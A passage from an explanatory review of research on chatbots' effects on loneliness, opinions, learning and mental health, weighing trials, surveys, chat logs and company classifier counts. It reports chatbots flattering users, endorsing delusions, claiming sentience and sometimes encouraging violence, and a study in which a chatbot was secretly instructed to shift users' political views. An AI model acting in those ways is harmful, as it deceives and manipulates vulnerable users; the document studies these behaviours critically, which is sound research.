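It was 23 (a difference of about 4 percentage points) for warm versions compared with cold ones, and 11 (about 9 points) for people who had a warm version and also discussed emotional topics.

"Harm" is a strong word for this, because the researchers classified patterns in people's ratings and did not diagnose addiction. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and sadness about an ending is not in itself unhealthy.

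One result did suggest harm to emotional health. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British policy debates with a chatbot. After a month, emotional health was 0.06 SD worse in the emotional-topics group than in the policy group. But the emotional-topics group did no worse than people in a separate trial who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the policy group did better than those people. The difference may therefore reflect a benefit from discussing policy more than harm from discussing emotional topics. This interpretation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly divide people between the two trials.

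### Giving people a companion, or taking chatbots away

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 90 people in each group, researchers comparing final scores could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more. Adjusting for people's starting scores might halve that minimum, but researchers would still probably miss an effect of 0.10 SD, the size Zhao and colleagues found when they took chatbots away.

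Guingrich and Graziano also report that people who saw Replika as more humanlike felt it had a greater impact on their social lives. "Impact" here includes both harms and benefits. Participants rated the effect on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, and the researchers measured how far each answer was from the neutral 4, so answers of 1 and 7 both got an impact score of 3. The researchers did not randomize how humanlike Replika seemed, so this is another correlation.

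In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after people got their chatbots back, at 0.16 SD. Perhaps they had kept some of the social habits they formed without AI. They also reported using AI less than the control group did, though usage records from the participants who shared them showed no significant difference. However, about 76% of the people who had given up chatbots for two weeks answered the follow-up, compared with 66% of those who had given them up for a day. If lonelier people in the two-week group were less likely to answer, that could account for part of the apparent lasting benefit.

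In a much smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), 11 frequent users in South Korea agreed to avoid chatbots and to fill in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. They made 200 entries. The study had no comparison group because all 11 gave up chatbots, but a larger trial could use similar diaries to record what people do instead of asking a chatbot. In most trials, researchers have to guess this.

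### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People can notice that they are lonely, but a chatbot might gradually change their political opinions without their noticing, especially if its owner wanted it to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot app they built.

The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and paid them to use the app for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's existing opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation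 with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

| Movement toward the chatbot's side (95% interval) | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion on basic income, three questions | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation changed opinion about ten times as much as the eight weeks did, and the 1-percentage-point shift could easily be due to chance.

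Part of the explanation is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics to discuss. Even so, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the secret instructions affected only people who had such a conversation, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark may be less persuasive than a sustained argument. Sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

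Velez and colleagues also studied dose in a better way. They replayed people's conversations from before the eight weeks through the persuasive chatbot to predict how often it would find an opening to persuade each person. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. But when the researchers compared the covert group with the others at each level of predicted openings, the effect was no larger for people with more predicted openings. Because the prediction used only earlier conversations, nothing that happened during the eight weeks could have distorted it the way a bad month distorted the invented loneliness trial.

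The comparison with the open conversation is a little unfair, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side experiment, the chatbot presented social media favorably, and an initial effect of 0.17 SD fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would drop from 0.36 SD to about 0.21 SD, which is still around six times the covert effect.

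### What this implies for slow drift

These results are good evidence against one fear, that a company could covertly shift public opinion on an issue of its choice by adding a line to its chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, and they deliberately created opportunities for the chatbot to influence users. Some users also noticed. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did (0.12 SD) and was slightly less inclined to keep using it (0.11 SD). A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but more people would probably notice.

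The experiment is much weaker evidence about influence that builds up over years. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, but each weekly estimate had a margin of error of 0.03 to 0.04 SD. If opinions had drifted by 0.005 SD a week, the total after eight weeks would have been 0.04 SD, well within the uncertainty of the final result, so a trial of this size and length could not have ruled out such a drift. At the same rate, the total after a year would be 0.26 SD, approaching the effect of the open conversation.

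Other kinds of influence might also work differently from a remark about basic income every few weeks. A chatbot's manner, for example, is present in every reply. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a warm version for a month came to believe more strongly that AI systems really are conscious than people who used a cold version, by 4.9 points out of 100. Among people who had only a single session, the researchers could detect no such difference a month later. So at least one belief shifted with repeated exposure, without anyone instructing the chatbot to argue for it. The covert chatbot also argued against what people already thought, whereas the worry about delusional spirals is that chatbots agree too readily.

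### What surveys of companion use add

Surveys can reach far more people than trials, including teenagers. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they could not determine whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link.

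A bigger sample would not remove this limit of the data. Suppose a survey of 1,000 young people finds 300 users of AI companions, of whom 120 (40%) are lonely, and 700 non-users, of whom 140 (20%) are lonely. Perhaps only 20% of the users would have been lonely without AI, and the companions made 60 people lonely. Or perhaps the companions made nobody lonely, and lonely people were more likely to use them (46%, compared with 24% of everyone else). Both explanations produce the same four numbers, which are all that a one-off survey records, and surveying more people would only make those numbers more precise.

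Repeated surveys of the same people help a little, but headlines can hide the remaining uncertainty. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the year-long study, found some evidence that each predicts the other. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) covered it under a headline claiming that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier".

Researchers can also adjust for differences between users and non-users, but only for those they measured. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported on research in which loneliness and number of friends barely predicted which young people became dependent on AI. Feeling like a burden to others predicted it much better. Users and non-users who are equally lonely could therefore still differ in other important ways when a survey compares them.

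The number of companion users depends heavily on the definition. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) put the figure at 72% of American teenagers, based on a survey that defined companions as "digital friends or characters" available to talk at any time and included general tools such as ChatGPT. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of the British adults had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily. If a survey groups people who tried a companion once with people who talk to one every night, any effect on the nightly users will be hard to see in the average.

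Those nightly users are also largely missing from the trials. Guingrich and Graziano had people use Replika for as little as ten minutes a day, and their youngest participant was 18. Kirk and colleagues also recruited only adults. We therefore can't tell from these trials whether companions contribute to the loneliness in Gallup's survey, least of all among 15-year-olds who sought one out and have been talking to it for a year.

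## Tests of what people can do once the chatbot is taken away

The trials of loneliness and dependence relied mostly on people's ratings of themselves. Researchers can measure skill more directly, by setting a task and seeing who can do it. But a chatbot can do much of the task, so to isolate skill loss, researchers randomly assign people to practice with or without one, then give everyone the same test without a chatbot. Ideally they test people again after a delay, because people soon forget part of what they learned.

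Few experiments meet this standard. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, surveyed 20 papers and selected only four with random assignment, an unaided test, a comparison group without AI and usable effect sizes.

The unaided test matters because scores with a chatbot can rise while learning falls. Suppose students do 20 algebra problems and then take a test without the chatbot. They would score 40% with no practice. Each problem they work through themselves adds two percentage points, even if they get it wrong, but copying an answer adds nothing.

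| | Practice alone | Chatbot that gives answers | Chatbot that gives only hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems worked through | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Answers copied | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Practice score | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Unaided test score | 80% | 56% | 80% |

The students in the middle column copy 12 correct answers and get half of the other eight problems right. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would conclude that both chatbots had helped.

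*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams where they couldn't. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, and not needing it

To tell a lost skill from one never learned, researchers need a test from before people had the chatbot. A programmer who can no longer find errors will score lower than before. A student who copied his way through algebra may still score higher than before, but by less than if he had not had the chatbot.

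Some people also stop practicing a skill for good reasons. Few accountants practice long division, and an unaided test would record that as a decline. Whether the decline matters depends on whether the tool will be available when they need it and whether they need the skill to check its work. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* raises the concern about checking, since chatbots often make false statements. Researchers could test how well people check a chatbot's work by giving them one with planted errors and counting how many they catch.

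Most of the experiments so far study people learning something new. They provide evidence about whether people fail to acquire skills, but little about whether competent adults lose skills after years of chatbot use.

### Answers to copy and explanations to read

The best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), took place in a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes practiced math in four 90-minute sessions. Some had no chatbot, some had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a version that gave hints without directly revealing the answer.

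Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without a chatbot but scored 17% lower on the unaided test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more and did about as well on the test as those without a chatbot. These results are similar to those in the invented algebra class.

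The 17% is a relative drop, which Contractor and Reyes put at 0.19 SD. The test came at the end of the same session, so it can't show what either group remembered a week later. But Bastani and colleagues decided at random who got which chatbot, so this is good evidence that changing the product can remove the harm. A company that measured only practice scores would have advertised the hint-giving version as a great success, even though students learned no more from it than they would have from a worksheet.

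A trial by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, found a similar loss among working programmers. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior programmers a task that required a Python library they didn't know, and let half use an AI assistant. On an unaided quiz right afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group did not finish the task significantly faster. With about 26 people in each group, the true gap in quiz scores could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 30 points. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code, though they chose how to use it.

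Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result. They gave 210 students at Middlebury, a selective American college, 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use the ordinary version of ChatGPT, and about 69% of that group did. On an unaided test that day, the students allowed to use ChatGPT scored 0.25 SD higher than the others. They were still ahead a week later, by 0.27 SD according to the paper's main results, though a later passage gives 0.20 SD.

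Cheating may explain part of the first gain. Students who had been allowed to use AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the tests that followed than the rest, 5% of whom did. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating accounts for 0.10 of the 0.25 SD gain. The estimate is rough because they did not randomize who cheated, and it covers only the first test. Some students looked things up even with proctors in the room, so researchers should be wary of "unaided" tests that people take at home.

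One likely reason ChatGPT helped at Middlebury and hurt in Turkey is that the students in Turkey had math answers to copy, while those at Middlebury had an unfamiliar topic to ask about. At Middlebury, 44% of the students allowed to use AI said they used it to explain concepts, and only 16% said they used it to draft text. Those who had it draft text wrote better essays than the comparison group that day but not a week later, whereas those who asked for explanations kept an advantage. These students also chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between heavy and light users in the loneliness trials.

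The Middlebury data also suggest why it is worth testing students after a delay. Students with low grades gained the most from AI on the first day (0.40 SD), but almost none of that gain remained a week later (0.03 SD). The study was too small to establish differences between subgroups, but this result is a reason to run a larger one.

Students are poor judges of how much AI helps them learn. Those who had not been allowed to use it guessed that it would have earned them 2.5 more correct answers on the ten-question test a week later, but the actual gain was about half a question. Surveys that ask students whether chatbots help them learn are therefore weak evidence.

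### Three tutor trials that disagree

One possible remedy is a tutor that guides students without giving answers. Three trials reported in 2026 tested tutors in real courses over weeks or months. One found a large gain, one a small gain, and one a large loss.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the most favorable result, from a trial with 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Google and its partner Fab AI randomly assigned half of the math classes in each school and grade to use a tutoring mode of the Gemini chatbot in half their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned each lesson and wrote the opening prompts, and students worked in pairs. Their scores rose 0.26 standard deviations more than those of students in the other classes.

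*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied remedial math in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In randomly chosen grades, students used Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add a GPT-4o study assistant to their course pages for a semester (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Across all courses, the gap was 0.29 SD and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

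| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the chats | Teachers, during lessons | Students, during required sessions | Students, whenever they liked |
| Use | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Median student sent messages on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Comparison group | Usual math lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
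| Outcome | Test by an outside firm | District's standard test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

The first two results conflict less than they seem to. The 95% interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, which includes the Tennessee estimates. Differences in how much students used the tutor could easily explain the rest of the gap. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo, but they sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The Tennessee trial therefore provides little evidence about how an AI tutor affects students who really talk to it.

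The comparison groups also differed. Fourteen of the 18 Tennessee schools already used some practice software in their ordinary remedial lessons. The Sierra Leonean students without Gemini had standard lessons in a country where qualified teachers are scarce, so a chatbot had more room to help. Google trained the teachers of both groups in the same way, but only the Gemini classes got tablets or computers and a new lesson structure. The trial can't separate the effects of those additions from the effect of the chatbot. Google acknowledges this, calling the program an integrated approach and not a technological fix.

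Google, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, hired Oxford MeasurEd to write and score the tests. The firm scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Students who were already good at math gained the most. By the report's estimates, a student one standard deviation (SD) below average gained only about 0.06 SD (0.258 − 0.195).

Google also equates the 0.26 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is large partly because the conversion uses a typical year of school in low- and middle-income countries, which adds only 0.15 to 0.22 SD. It doesn't show that American students would learn a year of math from eight weeks with Gemini.

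The Maryland result is harder to explain, because only about 15% of students used the assistant. If it affected only those who did, its average effect on their grades would be −0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about −1.9 SD, enough to move a typical student down to the 3rd percentile. Yet Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that around 40% of these users had only one session. Participation in online course activities was 0.90 SD lower in the sections with the assistant. If the share of users was also about 15% there, that would imply an absurd effect of −6 SD on each user.

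Something other than students' own chats must therefore account for most of the gap. Instructors who had the assistant may have posted fewer activities or answered fewer questions themselves, which would be a real effect of introducing it. Or the 15 instructors who got it may have been tougher graders. The trial had 2,379 students, but the researchers randomized only 30 instructors, so a few strict graders in the same group could make a large difference.

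Final grades are also a poor measure of unaided skill, because they usually include assignments that students can do with any chatbot. Students in both groups could use ChatGPT, so the trial tested the effect of adding one more chatbot to the usual ones. The added chatbot rarely worked as a tutor, since only two instructors ended the term with its tutoring mode switched on. The university's provost told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the study had produced no clear findings, which seems right. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, and better evidence that students may ignore an optional tutor.

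Other results make it less likely that AI is generally harmful in university courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students in which instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Students learned more, and their recorded course activity did not change. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from the AI and human tutors. Both trials tested AI that had been set up for a specific teaching job.

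Liu has also studied Goblins, an AI math tutor that an Arizona school district gave to 6,000 middle schoolers. Students who solved more than 50 problems with it over the year scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts this result with the Maryland trial. But the Arizona students weren't randomly assigned, and those who practiced more may have been more motivated, so the difference in methods alone could explain why the two results differ.

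### Brain recordings and colonoscopies

Two studies are often cited in arguments about skill loss, and both are weaker evidence than their reputations suggest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG). The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and many in it struggled to quote from essays they had just finished.

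Most of the recordings only show that people's brains behave differently while a machine does part of the writing, as they would with a calculator. The "accumulation of cognitive debt" in the subtitle would have to show up later, in unaided work. In a fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part, about nine of them from the ChatGPT group. The people they were compared with had already written three essays unaided in the lab, so practice could explain a difference. A better test would have a few hundred people write unaided a month later, with graders who don't know which group they came from.

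The colonoscopy study is more interesting because it is about experienced professionals who may have lost a skill they already had. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on live colonoscopy video. Doctors working without the software found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centers introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after.

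With 1,443 examinations, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers compared different patients in different months and had no comparison centers without the software. If the later patients were healthier or the doctors busier, the rate could have fallen even if nobody's skill had changed. Contractor and Reyes first say, fairly, that the study documents "patterns consistent with deskilling". But they conclude that it shows AI assistance "leads to skill deterioration", which a before-and-after comparison can't establish. Introducing the software at different centers in a random order would have given much stronger evidence.

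The software also only recognizes images. A doctor who stops scanning the screen carefully because the software will draw a box around anything suspicious relies on it for attention, whereas a student who asks a chatbot for an essay relies on it for ideas and wording. The study is a good reason to run similar tests on programmers, lawyers and doctors who use chatbots every day, but we can't infer their results from it.

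### From classrooms to a population

None of these experiments can show whether a country's students or workers are becoming less skilled, because that depends on how many people use chatbots in the harmful way. Suppose 40% of a country's students practice math by getting answers from a chatbot, and each scores 0.19 SD lower as a result, as in the Turkish experiment. The national average would fall by 0.4 × 0.19, or about 0.08 SD. If the other 60% gained 0.13 SD by asking for explanations, the average would stay about the same.

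To find out, researchers would have to give the same unaided tests to representative samples every year or two. The number of students they need in each round, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of *d* standard deviations between two rounds, is roughly

*n* = 2 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)²

For a fall of 0.08 SD, that is about 2,450 students. A real study would need several times more, because it would test whole schools to save money, and students at the same school resemble one another. That is still feasible, since PISA, the OECD's international test, already covers representative samples of 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* likewise argues that existing instruments could provide the missing evidence.

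For such tests, researchers would have to ask people what they use chatbots for as well as how often, because the experiments suggest that copying answers and asking for explanations have opposite effects. They would also need to include working adults, whose skills schools don't test. By retesting the same people in a standing panel, they could distinguish lost skills from skills never learned. A fall in scores still wouldn't prove that chatbots were responsible, but researchers could check whether it was concentrated in the skills and kinds of use that the experiments had identified.

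Testers could also let a random half of each sample use a chatbot on some questions. If unaided scores fell but people with a chatbot scored higher than ever, even when it made mistakes, much of the decline might be no more worrying than people getting worse at long division once they had calculators.

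## Conversation logs and company counts of users in trouble

Many people who have been through a delusional spiral still have the whole conversation. Chatbot companies hold other users' conversations, and two companies have published estimates of how many show signs that the user is in trouble. Both kinds of record are good evidence of what people and chatbots wrote to each other but much weaker evidence of what the chatbots caused.

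### Logs from 19 people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by chatbots, or through journalists who had investigated their stories. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions.

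The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Moore and colleagues defined 28 behaviors to look for. They couldn't label every message by hand, so they had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score each one from 0 to 10 on the relevant behaviors. A message counted as showing a behavior if it scored at least 7 for some behaviors, or at least 9 for others. One person's log made up 31% of all the messages, so the rates below are averages across participants. The last column shows how often a majority of human coders agreed with the model that a behavior was present, in a small check of each label.

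| Behavior | Share of that side's messages | Coders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |

The 65% covers everything the chatbot wrote, including "great idea" in reply to a harmless suggestion, so it isn't the share of delusional messages that the chatbot affirmed. The 29.4% is closer to what people worry about, and it is nearly twice the users' own rate of delusional messages.

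Some of these rates are probably too high. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, each for one behavior, the model marked the behavior as present in 49, while a majority of human reviewers did so in only 25. The rate for grand significance looks especially unreliable.

Moore and colleagues report that after users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in a third of cases, though another passage in the paper gives 17%. They checked by hand that the users' 82 messages were violent, but human coders agreed with the model's label for only 3 of the 10 chatbot messages it had marked as facilitating violence. Only two of the 19 participants had sent more than four of the 82 messages, so the figure is weak evidence of how chatbots usually respond.

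The logs show that long, dangerous conversations happen and how they unfold. One participant raised objections from articles and people they knew, but the chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the participant that their discovery had put them in danger. Another participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A few such cases are enough to refute a claim that a chatbot's safeguards always work.

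But these 19 people were selected because they had come to harm, so they can't show how common such cases are. Their logs also can't show which features of the conversations mattered, because there are no logs from unharmed users to compare them with. In 18 of the 19 logs, for example, the chatbot claimed to be sentient or to have emotions. If it did the same in 18 of 19 equally long logs from unharmed users, those claims would not help explain the harm. If it did so in only 6 of those 19, the odds of finding such a claim would be (18 ÷ 1) ÷ (6 ÷ 13) = 39 times as high in the harmed group.

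Epidemiologists linked smoking to lung cancer with case-control studies, which compare people who have a condition with people who don't. Researchers could run one for chatbots by applying Moore and colleagues' labels to the conversations of a comparison group. Even a large difference between the groups wouldn't rule out reverse causation, because someone who is becoming delusional may be more likely to ask a chatbot whether it is alive.

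### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, started instead from ordinary use, with a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which gave them access that outsiders lack.

Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the remaining 110,233.

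Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

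The mild category is very broad. It includes a chatbot letting a mistaken statistic pass and a user asking whether to send a message now. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, and found that users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. In the second group, people had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then come back to say they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never return to say so.

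Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than conversations in general. This fits the experiments in which people liked flattering replies, but nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less accommodating answer. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, partly because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier used to identify these cases. Ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, so a company that relied on ratings would get little warning about these users.

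### A rise with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 had come out shortly before the sharpest rise. Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new models fully explain the increase, because it built up over several months. Conversations on risky topics also became more common, but that can't fully explain it either, since the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations.

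The researchers also point out that better models could cause such a rise by giving people less to complain about. Suppose that 1,000 users each rate one conversation in a month. 400 are complaining about basic mistakes, and 30, or 3%, have had a potentially disempowering conversation. If a better model prevents 300 of the complaints, only 700 ratings remain, and the share of potentially disempowering conversations rises to 4.3% although there are still only 30.

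### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The Decoder calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the first figure equals about 560,000 people and each of the others about 1.2 million.

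These figures are prevalences, the share of a group that has a condition during some period. They don't measure ChatGPT's effect, because some of the people counted would probably have shown the same signs without it. ChatGPT might even have calmed some users who would otherwise have shown signs, which would lower the 0.07%.

OpenAI's 0.07% is hard to compare with published rates of psychosis because clinical studies often count people over a year, while OpenAI counted them over a week. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people show signs every week, to about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%), if different people do each week. OpenAI also counted possible signs in chats, which are not diagnoses.

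### When most of the alarms are false

OpenAI, Anthropic, and Moore and colleagues all depended on classifiers, which are programs that sort messages, conversations or users into categories. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. If *p* is the true prevalence, then

share flagged = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

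The first part of the sum is the true cases and the second is the false alarms. Among a million users with a true prevalence of 0.07%, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity catches 630 of the 700 true cases. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 999 people, so only about 39% of the users it flags are true cases. The other rows in the table show what happens if the classifier is slightly worse or the number of true cases doubles.

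| Per million users | True cases | Correct flags | False alarms | Total flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 700 | 630 | 999 | 1,629 | 39% |
| Specificity falls to 99.8% | 700 | 630 | 1,999 | 2,629 | 24% |
| True cases double | 1,400 | 1,260 | 999 | 2,259 | 56% |

If specificity drops by a tenth of a percentage point, the count rises by 61%, while doubling the true cases raises it by only 39%. Someone who saw only the totals could mistake the effect of a software update for a mental health crisis. Specificity could also fall without an update, for instance if news stories about "AI psychosis" led thousands of healthy people to ask ChatGPT about the symptoms.

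OpenAI explains the problem of false alarms in a footnote and warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with these. But its post doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. A specificity of 99.9% would produce false alarms for about 0.1% of users, more than the 0.07% OpenAI reported in total. The classifier must therefore be more specific than that, or OpenAI must have corrected the count.

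Correcting a count requires knowing the specificity very precisely. To measure a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 380,000 conversations from users who were not in trouble. For their main ratings, Sharma and colleagues had a person check 50 conversations. Claude's severity rating matched the person's exactly in 74% of them and was within one level in 96%.

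An error of one level matters a great deal for the rarest category. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential, so if Claude misclassified 5% of the moderate conversations as severe, the severe count would rise by about a quarter. Of the roughly 7,200 conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs, about 720 were counted as ones in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in ten of the 7,200 could have produced that entire count. Sharma and colleagues tested the classifier they used on only a handful of examples.

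It takes less work to have people read the conversations that the classifier flags. Moore and colleagues did this for the two most sensitive labels. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. Such checks remove most false alarms but don't find the cases the classifier missed, so people would also have to read a sample of the unflagged conversations, concentrating on those that nearly met the threshold.

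To measure trends, researchers can run the same classifier on old and new conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did with their year of ratings. A change in the classifier therefore can't explain the rise they found, but changes in who gave ratings or how people wrote could have affected it.

### How logs could support claims about cause

Logs record the order of events, which helps with reverse causation. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. But the usual rate here is the average across all conversations, including those about work or physics. Suppose that 10% of messages belong to romantic conversations, and that the chatbot is never romantic elsewhere. Suppose also that in romantic conversations, half of all three-message stretches contain a romantic message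 from the chatbot, whatever the user has just written. The average rate is then 5%, and the rate after a romantic message from the user is 50%, which is ten times as high even though no single message from the user had any effect.

Chatbot replies are partly random, which makes a much better comparison possible. When a user hints at a delusion, the same chatbot might endorse the idea or challenge it. A company could rerun the model 100 times on the conversation up to that point. If 50 of the replies endorsed the delusion, chance in effect decided which kind of reply this user received. Researchers could gather thousands of such moments and compare what users wrote after an endorsement with what they wrote after a challenge. They would need the exact model, settings and memory from the time of the conversation. The comparison would also measure only the effect of a single reply, while a spiral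 may depend on hundreds.

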